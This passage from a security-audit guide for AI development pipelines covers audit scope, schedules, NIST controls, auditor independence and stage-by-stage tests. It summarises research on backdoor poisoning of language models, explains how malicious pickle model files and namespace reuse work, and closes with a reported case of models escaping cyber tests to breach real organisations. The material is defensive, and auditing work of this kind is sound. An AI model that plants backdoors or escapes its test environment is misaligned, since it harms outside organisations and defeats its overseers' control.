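| Criteria | The company's own rules for SL2 and tier 3, plus selected NIST controls |
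| Evidence | Settings and logs that the auditor exports, or watches someone export |
| Independence | Nobody audits a system they built or run, and the auditor reports to the board |
| Follow-up | An owner, a deadline and a retest for each finding |

The audit's scope needs the most care. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit can be accurate about the system it covered and still mislead people about the company. In one of their examples, a developer protects its public service well but leaves its training machines and weights storage exposed. In another, the auditor examines the best-known model and misses internal ones with wider permissions.

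The example company's audit has to include corporate IT, because it is supposed to establish whether corporate IT and the AI development environment are really separate. The auditor therefore has to examine both ends of every connection between them.

An administrator's assurance that the backups are encrypted is weak evidence. The auditor gets much better evidence by watching someone try and fail to read a backup on a machine without access to the keys.

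### How often to check

If a mistaken permission can appear on any day, a regular check finds it after half the interval on average. That means six months for a yearly check, about six and a half weeks for a quarterly one and 15 days for a monthly one. More frequent checks take more work. The AI environment has accounts for 34 people and 45 programs, and reviewing one might take 20 minutes:

79 accounts × 20 minutes ≈ 26 hours per review

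Quarterly reviews would take about 105 hours a year and monthly ones 316. The company therefore reviews every account quarterly and looks each month only at those that have changed.

Brundage and colleagues recommend matching each check to how fast its subject changes. The example company's schedule follows that advice:

| When | What | Why this interval |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Firewall rules, permissions, public links, reads of the weights | Over an ordinary office connection, the weights could leave in 19 minutes |
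| Monthly | Leavers' accounts, changed accounts, expired firewall exceptions, overdue findings | The list is short, and people still remember why they made each change |
| Quarterly | Every account in the AI environment, a test restore from backup, the list of suppliers | Roles and projects change over a few months |
| Yearly | The whole pipeline, including buildings, staff procedures and the audit plan itself | These change slowly, and an outsider needs weeks to examine them |

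Some events should trigger an audit of the affected parts without waiting for the next date:

- **A new cluster:** before it receives real data, because installers often leave behind default passwords and temporary connections.
- **A new supplier:** before anyone signs the contract, while the company can still change the terms.
- **A more capable model:** before training starts, because it may attract stronger attackers and need a higher security level. The company should check again before the model runs code, in case it can get through barriers that held earlier models.
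- **An incident:** as soon as the security team has saved the logs, to find out whether the same weakness exists elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. If the yearly report assumes a single gateway and the company adds a second, that part of the report is out of date.

### NIST's controls and the unfinished AI overlays

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of about a thousand security and privacy controls. Organisations usually start from a baseline, a ready-made selection for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. The numbered controls give an auditor definite points to examine:

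| Control | Question at the example company |
|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Can each account do only what its work requires? |
| SC-7(10), prevent exfiltration | Does the limit on outgoing data cover every route? |
| SC-32, system partitioning | Are the weights and the training jobs really in separate zones? |
| CA-7, continuous monitoring | Do the automatic checks cover every machine, and does someone read the alarms? |
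| CA-8, penetration testing | Has anyone tried to get from an office laptop to the weights? |

The moderate baseline leaves out three controls, SC-7(10), SC-32 and CA-8. The example company adds them because a company could meet the baseline in full without limiting outgoing data or hiring someone to attempt a break-in.

NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular kinds of AI system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, one will link the controls to existing NIST guidance for AI developers. A company with its own training pipeline needs this overlay most, but NIST has not yet published a draft.

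So far, NIST has published an outline for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. In it, NIST (2026) planned to issue the first full drafts by the middle of the year. The developers' volume was to be the fourth of five, all due to be finished in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists no later draft. In that update, NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS because a presidential order had told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

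The outline assumes that an organisation already has the moderate baseline in place. The example company can therefore start with that baseline and use RAND's levels and the ETSI standard for the AI-specific parts.

### What a certificate shows about an AI pipeline

Customers often ask suppliers for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To get a certificate, a company must assess its risks, choose controls and satisfy an outside body that it keeps reviewing them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

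Either document is reasonable evidence that a company does routine things reliably, such as closing former employees' accounts and following up incidents. But the company chooses which systems to include, so an AI developer could truthfully advertise a certificate that covers its customer service but not its training cluster. Neither standard specifically requires a separate AI development environment, a cap on outgoing data, or tests for poisoned training data.

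Before relying on a supplier's certificate, the example company should check that the scope statement covers the systems that will hold its data. In a SOC 2 report, it should also read the list of failed tests, because an accountant can give a favourable opinion despite several failures.

A newer product pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls it a promising step, though her firm sells AI assessments. The tests cover how agents behave, so they probably reveal little about who can access the model weights.

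### Who should do the audit

Organisations that assess their own security often overlook serious gaps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), gives two American examples. Health regulators at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to judge their own security. When the regulators began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense let contractors vouch for themselves until audits in 2019 found some without multi-factor login. Many contractors now need an outside assessment to win contracts.

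| | Internal auditor | Contracted firm | Government-linked team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Knows the systems and can look at any time | Sees what the contract allows, usually for a few weeks | Broad where a law or federal contract requires it, otherwise by invitation |
| Independence | Weak, because the company controls the auditor's pay and career | Better, but the firm may want the next contract | Doesn't need the company's money, but the state may also be a customer |
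| Secrecy | Findings stay inside the company | Outsiders learn the company's weaknesses | May know classified attack methods but be unable to explain a finding; the state learns the company's secrets |
| Best use | Monthly and quarterly reviews | Yearly audit | Laboratories that expect attacks by states |

Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors are not independent enough to reassure outsiders. They want lead auditors to own no shares in the company and firms to keep auditing separate from consulting. The fee should not depend on the result, although even a fixed fee leaves the auditor hoping for repeat business.

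Other industries often treat an audit firm as too dependent on a client that supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. If the example company pays $60,000 for its yearly audit, a small firm with $400,000 in total fees would reach the 15% level. Such a limit may be hard to apply to frontier AI, where auditors have only a few possible clients.

The example company asks someone from its finance department's audit team to do the monthly and quarterly reviews. For the yearly audit, it hires a firm that had no part in designing the separation. The outside auditors can check who has access to the weights without getting access themselves. They use a company laptop and a read-only account that expires when the work ends. The report stays inside the AI environment because it would help an intruder.

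### Levels of assurance for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the most advanced developers. These audits would cover misuse and unintended model behaviour as well as security. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and access | Cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks; use of several model versions and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides |
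| AAL-2 | Months; internal records, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years; access to all models and the right to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

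They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former OpenAI policy chief who founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which is behind the AIUC-1 certificate. The levels are still useful because an auditor who uses them must state what remains unchecked.

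An AAL-1 audit would cost the example company more than the $256,000 it spent on its new environment, and much of the work would be testing the model's behaviour. But the company can borrow the idea by asking its auditor to list everything they accepted without verification in preparing the report.

### RAND's four governance models

An audit has little effect if the developer can ignore it. Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to make frontier developers improve their security:

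| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | If a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Fines, suspended work, public naming |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models US agencies use | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of permission to serve agencies |
| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Accredited outside assessors | Loss of the certificate, public naming |
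| Self-regulation with government help | Any developer that wishes | Nobody is required to | No formal penalty |

The first option would give the most protection and impose the heaviest burden. Federal authorisation would be quicker to introduce, because it builds on existing purchasing rules, but it would miss developers that don't serve the government. Industry certification would draw on the developers' own expertise, but comparable schemes for payment cards and the electricity grid have relied on government-authorised powers that the AI industry lacks. Mitch and colleagues think the choice should depend mainly on how much harm a stolen or sabotaged model could do, and they don't recommend one option over the others.

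In the illustration of the first model, the strictest rules apply to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example company's AI model, at about 6.3 × 10^24, would be in the middle tier, which requires baseline controls and a yearly audit. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

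The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some at a White House meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX:

| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
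| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting by the target date.

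Critics focus on how much the companies can decide for themselves. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who may audit or what independence requires, so a company could hire the firm that designed its controls. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers can set the scope and scale of their own oversight. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, notes that the accord leaves "robust internal controls" undefined and gives no way to measure them. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, the companies don't have to publish the results.

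In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated binding national security agreements with companies objects that nobody can enforce a statement that companies "should" do something.

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* is more favourable to the accord, which it considers significant because leading companies have endorsed the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. It also warns that detailed technical rules could soon become outdated.

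The accord is closest to RAND's self-regulation model, with an outside auditor added. It may do little to separate AI development from corporate IT, because the risks it names mainly concern what models can do. An auditor could apparently meet its terms without asking who can copy the weights. The December commitments will be more useful if the companies publish each auditor's name, scope and relevant business ties.

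### How many machine accounts to sample

An auditor often can't examine everything. Suppose that, by the time of the yearly audit, new projects have brought the example company's machine accounts back up to 400, with 45 in the AI environment and 355 in corporate IT. Software can list every account's permissions, but a person has to judge whether each account needs them. At 20 minutes per account, reviewing all 400 would take 133 hours, while reviewing a random sample of 60 would take 20 hours.

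If 5% of the accounts have excess rights, each account drawn has a 95% chance of being fine. The chance that all 60 are fine is about:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6%

The exact figure is slightly lower, at 3.6%, because the auditor never draws the same account twice. A sample of 60 would therefore almost certainly reveal a problem this common, but it is much less reliable for rarer ones:

| Accounts with excess rights | Chance that a sample of 60 misses them all |
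|---|---|
| 4 (1%) | 52% |
| 8 (2%) | 27% |
| 20 (5%) | 3.6% |
| 40 (10%) | 0.1% |

The auditor would have to examine 211 accounts to get the chance of missing all four bad ones below 5%. A clean sample of 60 suggests that excess rights are not widespread, but there could still be several bad accounts.

A thief may need only one bad account if it can open the weights storage, and a sample of 60 accounts misses any particular account 85% of the time. On average, the sample would include only about seven of the 45 accounts in the AI environment. The auditor should therefore check all 45 and sample 60 of the other 355, which takes 35 hours in total.

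The auditor also has to draw the sample from a list exported directly from the login systems. A spreadsheet that administrators keep by hand may omit forgotten accounts, which are the most likely to have excess rights.

### Grading findings and checking the repairs

The example company grades each finding by how close it would bring an intruder to the weights or customer data, and how easily. The repair deadlines for critical and moderate findings follow an example Mitch and colleagues give for a regulator.

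| Grade | Example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | An office laptop can open the weights storage | Block the route the same day; finish the repair within 30 days |
| Moderate | A training job can read a customer's data that it doesn't need | 90 days |
| Low | A firewall exception has no named owner | Before the next yearly audit |

A thirty-day deadline alone would be far too long for a critical finding, since an intruder could copy the weights in minutes. The auditor should also consider findings together. For example, two moderate findings are critical in combination if one lets an intruder into the build server and the other lets that server write to the training machines.

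Each finding goes to one named person with the authority and budget to fix it. If that person can't meet the deadline, an executive has to accept the remaining risk in writing, with an expiry date. Otherwise, an inconvenient finding can stay open for years.

The auditor closes a finding only after repeating the original test. If three of the 60 accounts sampled from corporate IT have excess rights, that suggests about 18 of the 355 do, though the true number could easily be half or twice that. Correcting only the three would leave most of the accounts with excess rights unchanged. The owner therefore has to find out how the accounts got those rights, perhaps from a template that grants too much, and search all 355 for the same fault. The auditor then repeats the test on a fresh sample of 60, because the owner knows which accounts were in the first one.

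## Examining the pipeline stage by stage

In the first week of the yearly audit, the example company's auditor maps the pipeline's servers and datasets, because nobody can check one they don't know about. The auditor then follows the map from where data comes in to the machines that handle customer requests.

### Drawing the map

The auditor starts with the hash of the weights on a serving machine and works backwards to the job that converted the weights file, the checkpoint it came from, the training run that saved the checkpoint, and the code, packages and data that run used. Each link should come from a record made at the time, and any link that a researcher has to supply from memory is an audit finding.

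This trace shows only what went into one model, so the auditor also exports lists of machines from the scheduler, accounts from the login system, files from storage and keys from the key service. Anything on these lists that is missing from the trace is either unused or forgotten.

The diagram has a box for every system, including outside ones such as a labelling firm's, and an arrow for every connection. Each arrow is marked with the account the connection uses and what it carries. The auditor then compares the diagram with two weeks of firewall logs. Suppose the diagram has 31 arrows and the logs show those 31 connections plus three more. The auditor has to investigate all three, and one leads to the finding worked through at the end of this section.

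### What to check at each stage

| Stage | What can go wrong | Evidence | Test | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and labelling | Outsiders plant text; a labeller gives false answers | Source list, collection dates, labellers' IDs | Trace 50 random documents; slip in items with known answers | A document with no source, or a label with no labeller |
| Storage | Someone alters or copies files | Permissions, key-service log, signed hashes | Try to overwrite a test file from a training job's account | The write succeeds or leaves no log entry |
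| Code and build servers | One person slips in harmful code | Review records, build accounts | Submit a harmless change and try to approve it alone | The change reaches the cluster |
| Software dependencies | A malicious package gets in | Lock files, staging records | Compare the packages on five machines with the lock file | An unlisted package or version |
| Notebooks | Keys and customer records stay in saved output | Saved notebooks | Search for both; rerun a notebook from the top | A working key, or a customer record outside tier 3 |
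| Training jobs | Someone alters a checkpoint or the settings | Job settings, permissions, signatures | Change one byte of a test checkpoint and restart the job | Training resumes |
| Experiment trackers | A dashboard shows results or accepts commands without a login | Web addresses, login settings | Open each address without logging in | Anything beyond a login page |
| Model stores | A file runs code, or nobody knows its origin | File formats, signatures, sources | Try to load an unsigned model and a harmless pickle file | Either one loads |
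| Evaluation tools | Someone fakes results to get a model approved | Questions, settings, model hashes, scores | Rerun three past evaluations | The record doesn't identify the model, or the scores don't match |
| Hand-over to serving | An unapproved model goes live | Approvals, hashes on each server | Repeat the conversion and compare the files | A server holds a file nobody approved |

*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an open project, also covers most of these risks. It lists mitigations and likely consequences for each threat but doesn't set pass criteria, so a company has to choose its own.

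The auditor agrees each test with the system's owner beforehand and uses harmless files. The contract may be the only evidence for a stage that a supplier runs. It should specify whether the supplier may train on the company's data, how quickly the supplier must report an incident and whether the company may audit the supplier.

### How little poisoned data is enough

An attacker who poisons training data often wants a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents this takes. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of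 every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger.

For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large datasets safer.

The example company's model is five times larger than any in this experiment, so the number might not carry over. If it does, the 250 documents would be hidden among 38 billion web pages. An auditor who read a random million pages would have this chance of seeing even one:

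1,000,000 × 250 ÷ 38 billion ≈ 0.0066, or 0.7%

Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more dangerous attack. The researchers trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The planted documents read like ordinary technical notes, but they stated that file paths containing "anthropic" call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server.

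With 0.1% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest agent issued this command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts with such paths. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 documents, with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every backdoor.

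### Getting planted text into the data

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on a web page would end up in a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters:

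0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to visit about 190,000 pages and post on the 6,300 or so that have comments, which commenting software could manage. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes every comment section accepts the post. Text in advertisements almost never got through, because it doesn't appear in the part of the page that crawlers save.

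Attackers can also use the split-view attack described earlier, which can affect many items at once. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 could buy control of around 40,000 images, or 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images.

It is unclear whether larger models are easier or harder to poison. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoning success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 93% in the largest. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one brand over another and found that later training on clean data removed more of it from larger models, leaving about 40% of the effect in a model of 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one of 709 million. One possible reason for the difference between the two results is that clean data often bears on a general opinion, such as a brand preference, but rarely contradicts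 a rule about an unusual trigger.

### What an auditor can test about the data

Ordinary tests of ability don't reveal a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. An auditor therefore can't certify that a model is free of planted behaviour, but can check whether the company could trace and remove bad data.

The auditor picks 50 documents at random from the final training files and asks for each one's source and collection date. As a drill, they also name one website and ask which checkpoints were trained on its pages. A team that needs a month to answer could not respond to a real warning in time.

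The settings that control the mix of data need the same scrutiny as the data. A developer might draw 80% of the training text from trusted sources, 15% from news and 5% from forums. Someone who raises the forum share to 15% changes no documents but triples the model's exposure to anything planted in the forums. The auditor compares the settings the training job used with the approved ones.

Fewer people handle labelled examples, but each example has more influence on the model. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, the later training on example answers, an attack's success also depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. They note that contractors often supply this data and that an attacker might infiltrate them, though few researchers have studied how practical this is. A company can check labellers' work by mixing in questions with known answers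 and having two people label part of each batch. If it records who labelled what, it can then compare labellers.

Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, because some poison may still get through. The auditor can test this check with a harmless command that fetches a script from an unapproved internal address. If the agent's machine runs the command, the check has failed.

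### Code, packages and notebooks

A change to a model's code can add a backdoor without any poisoned data. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends two-person review and warns against letting developers bring unreviewed changes from their own machines into an important training run. The auditor compares the hash of the code each job ran with the hash of the reviewed version, because a job may run code that differs from what was reviewed.

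Packages go through the staging area, which would have delayed the malicious LiteLLM release. But AI coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and wait for someone to install it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found 104 names that all five AI models it tested invented, 88 for Python's package index and 16 for JavaScript's. Outsiders can't register some of these names. A security firm reviewed 18 JavaScript names from an earlier version of the list and found six that nobody could exploit.

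The auditor extracts every package name from the company's code and notebooks and looks for names that are missing from the mirror. A missing name may be a typo or a name that a coding assistant made up, and an attacker could register either one and publish malware under it. A three-day waiting period would not help if the attacker registered the name months ago, so whoever approves a new package should also check who publishes it and whether the project has a history.

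Auditors can search the saved output of notebooks for keys and customer records. Rerunning a few notebooks in a clean container shows whether they depend on files or packages that nobody recorded.

### Model files that run code when opened

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains a list of instructions, and Python rebuilds the object by carrying them out. Most of them do routine work, such as creating a list and filling it with numbers. But the instructions can also import almost any Python function and call it. A malicious model file might work like this:

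1. It imports the function that passes commands to the operating system.
2. It supplies a command, such as one that sends the machine's keys to the attacker.
3. It calls the function with that command.
4. It rebuilds the model as usual, so the researcher notices nothing.

The attack succeeds as soon as someone loads the file, even if nobody ever uses the model.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the weights and the information needed to read them, so a file contains no code to run. GGUF, which suits programs that run language models, is similarly restricted. The Coalition for Secure AI bans pickle and also lists ONNX and SavedModel among the secure alternatives. Safetensors is a better default than those two because, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) caution in *PickleBall*, both allow some operations that an attacker could abuse, although nobody has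 reported a real attack.

Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of the repositories on Hugging Face with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads. Usage has probably fallen, but by less than these figures suggest, because the later survey covered only repositories created in the previous year. It still found 9,544 pickle files, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

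A company that downloads only well-known language models can still end up with pickle files. Developers often keep an old pickle copy beside the safetensors version, and people who adapt a model may add a pickle file containing their training settings. The auditor should identify formats from the files' contents, since file extensions are unreliable.

A model download can be dangerous even when its weights are in a safe format. The repository can also contain Python code, which Hugging Face's software runs if the user turns on an option called trust_remote_code, so the auditor searches the company's scripts for this option. Someone can also hide malware in the weights themselves, though another program would have to extract and run it.

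### How far to trust a scanner

Scanners inspect a pickle file without loading it. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones:

| Scanner | Files it could scan, out of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
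| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner could not read. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and failed to scan another nine, so a company that admitted every file that raised no warning would have let in 16 of the 92, or 17%. None of the three older scanners could read seven files that hid their instructions in unusual packaging, although ordinary AI software would have loaded them. A company should therefore reject any file that its scanner fails to read.

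False alarms are also a problem, because a reviewer who sees many of them soon stops reading the warnings. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, would flag about 29 of every 100 harmless files. Qin and colleagues manually inspected the 21 files in the survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found them all harmless.

DITTO does better because it looks at how a file uses a suspicious function instead of relying on the function's name. It passes a summary to a language model, which judges the intent. Its accuracy depends heavily on which model is used. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real harm, while with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. A skilled attacker might also write text into the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues assembled the test set themselves, partly from attacks they had discovered,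 so DITTO's score needs independent confirmation.

A restricted loader is safer than a scanner because it blocks every function that isn't on a short list of allowed ones. Kellas and colleagues tested PyTorch's restricted loader and found that it blocked all 84 malicious files, but also 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own tool, PickleBall, builds a separate list of allowed functions for each software library. It also blocked every malicious file, but blocked only 51 harmless ones.

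Some libraries respond to such refusals by turning off the restricted loader for their users. The restricted loader has been the default only since PyTorch 2.6, so the auditor checks the installed version and searches the company's scripts and libraries for code that disables the loader. The safest routine is to convert each outside pickle file to safetensors once, on a disposable virtual machine without keys or network access, and admit only the converted file.

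### When a model's name changes hands

Programs usually fetch models from Hugging Face by author and model name. If an author deletes their account, anyone can register the name again and upload a different model at the same address. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, call this model namespace reuse.

Researchers found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues whose authors' accounts no longer existed on Hugging Face. For each catalogue, they registered one of these account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When they deployed the models through the catalogues, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. In Google's case, this was a container with limited reach. Google has since begun scanning daily for such models and blocking their deployment.

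A transfer of ownership is harder to notice than a deletion because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so programs keep working. If the old owner then deletes the account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same programs receive the attacker's model.

The auditor can check for both cases with a short script that requests every outside model and dataset named in the company's code. A 404 response means the model is gone. A 307 response means it has moved, and the auditor checks whether the old account still exists. Any program that fetches a model by name alone fails the audit, even if the name is safe today.

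OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* gives the usual remedy of pinning each model to a specific commit and keeping a copy in trusted storage. A commit is a recorded version of a repository, and its identifier depends on the contents, so a new owner can't simply attach the same identifier to a different model. The example company's training jobs can't reach Hugging Face, but its staging area can, and it would fetch the wrong model if a request gave only the model's name.

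### Dashboards, cluster managers and running jobs

Experiment trackers record the settings and scores of each training run, and cluster managers start and stop jobs. Both usually have a web page for researchers. Some require no login by default because their designers expected them to run on a trusted network. An unprotected tracker can reveal months of research know-how. An unprotected cluster manager is worse, since anyone who can load its page may be able to run code on the training machines.

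The auditor tries every dashboard address without logging in, from an office laptop, a researcher's dedicated laptop and inside an ordinary training job. The test from inside a job is the easiest to forget. A firewall may block office laptops from the cluster manager but still let every job send it commands. One malicious package in a job could then take over the whole cluster. The auditor also sends a harmless command directly to the address that programs use, because a tool may protect its web page but leave that address open.

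The Coalition for Secure AI describes an insider who compromises a long training run by altering the latest checkpoint and then crashing the job. The job restarts from the altered file and training continues normally. The example company signs its checkpoints, but the signature helps only if the training program verifies it on restart. The company can check this in a few minutes by changing one byte of a checkpoint in a small test run and restarting the job.

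### What signatures and bills of materials prove

A company that can't say where a model came from can't tell whether the next security warning affects it. Several kinds of record help, and each proves something different:

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same one that somebody hashed earlier | Who made it |
| Signature | Someone with the signing key signed this exact file | Whether they checked it, and whether a thief had the key |
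| Signed build record | A particular system made the file from the listed inputs | Whether the inputs were harmless |
| Bill of materials | What the maker says the product contains | Whether the list is complete |

If a developer trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, the signature is still valid, so the company needs other evidence about everything that happened before the signing.

A build record documents part of how a model was made. SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built, sets out what the record should contain and how well the build system must protect it. The build system should write the record automatically, because a person who tampers with a model could also write a false account of it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends refusing to deploy any model without a proper record of its origin.

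A software bill of materials lists the packages in a product. An AI bill of materials adds the datasets, the starting model and known limitations. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests documenting the data in a manifest with each source's version and origin, a hash of its contents, the number of tokens and every processing step.

To test a bill of materials, the auditor takes five packages from a training machine and looks for them in the bill, then takes five from the bill and looks for them on the machine. The first comparison finds omissions, and the second finds entries that someone copied from an old version. As a drill, the auditor can also name a package version and ask which models the company built with it. With good records, an engineer can answer within minutes.

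Rebuilding a product from its parts is the strongest check, but repeating a three-month training run is impractical. The final conversion for the serving machines takes only minutes, so the auditor has an engineer repeat that step from the signed checkpoint. If the result differs from the file on the serving machines, the engineer has to explain why. Some conversion tools write the date into the file, which is harmless, but a difference in the weights is a problem.

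### One finding, from evidence to retest

One of the three unlisted connections in the firewall logs is a nightly transfer from a shared model folder to the zone where the company prepares customer data. The folder contains a small outside model that scores documents for quality. The auditor collects the following evidence:

- The file is a pickle, and the script that loads it switches off the restricted loader.
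- All 30 researchers can overwrite it.
- The job that loads it can unwrap the customers' data keys.
- The staging record gives the author's name but no commit, and Hugging Face returns a 404 for that name.

The auditor sets up a copy of the job with artificial records and replaces the model with a harmless pickle file that writes one line to a log when opened. The line is in the log the next morning, which shows that the job ran the file's code. An intruder with one researcher's stolen session could therefore have run code in the same environment as 10 TB of customer data, so the auditor rates the finding critical.

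The company stops the transfer the same day and makes the folder read-only. The security team then looks for signs that someone has already used this route. The model's hash still matches the staging record, so nobody has changed it since it arrived. A list of its instructions shows only the routine steps for rebuilding a model, and the key service's log contains no unusual requests. These checks don't show whether the model's scores can be trusted, and those scores helped decide which pages went into the training data.

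The head of data preparation is responsible for the repair. Since nobody can find out who trained the old model, her team trains a replacement, saves it as safetensors and signs it. The two models give different results for 212 of 10,000 test pages. Two people read all 212 and find no site or subject that the old model favoured, which is mildly reassuring.

The team also finds that the file arrived inside a dataset. The staging area chose its checks by the label on the request form, so nobody applied the rules for models. Staging now inspects the contents of every bundle. The team then searches the company's code, finds six more scripts that switch off the restricted loader, and corrects them.

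On day 24, the auditor repeats the original test and adds three others:

| Test | First audit | Day 24 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a harmless pickle file in the model folder | It ran | Refused | Refused |
| Load the signed model with one byte changed | Not possible, as the old model had no signature | Refused | Refused |
| Overwrite the model from a researcher's account | Succeeded | Refused | Refused |
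| Send a renamed pickle file through staging inside a dataset | Not tested | Admitted | Rejected |

The last test fails on day 24 because the auditor put the file in a compressed archive inside another archive, and staging opened only the outer one. The team changes staging to unpack every layer and to reject anything it can't open. The auditor closes the finding on day 28, two days before the deadline.

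## Testing whether the separation and the alarms work

The example company's auditor compared the pipeline diagram with two weeks of firewall logs and found three connections missing from the diagram. But the logs record only the connections that programs tried to make, so an open route that went unused in those two weeks would be missing from both the diagram and the logs. To find such routes, someone has to try every path they can think of into and out of the environment.

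### Tests that were not offline

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. In these tests, a model must break into a fictional target and find hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations.

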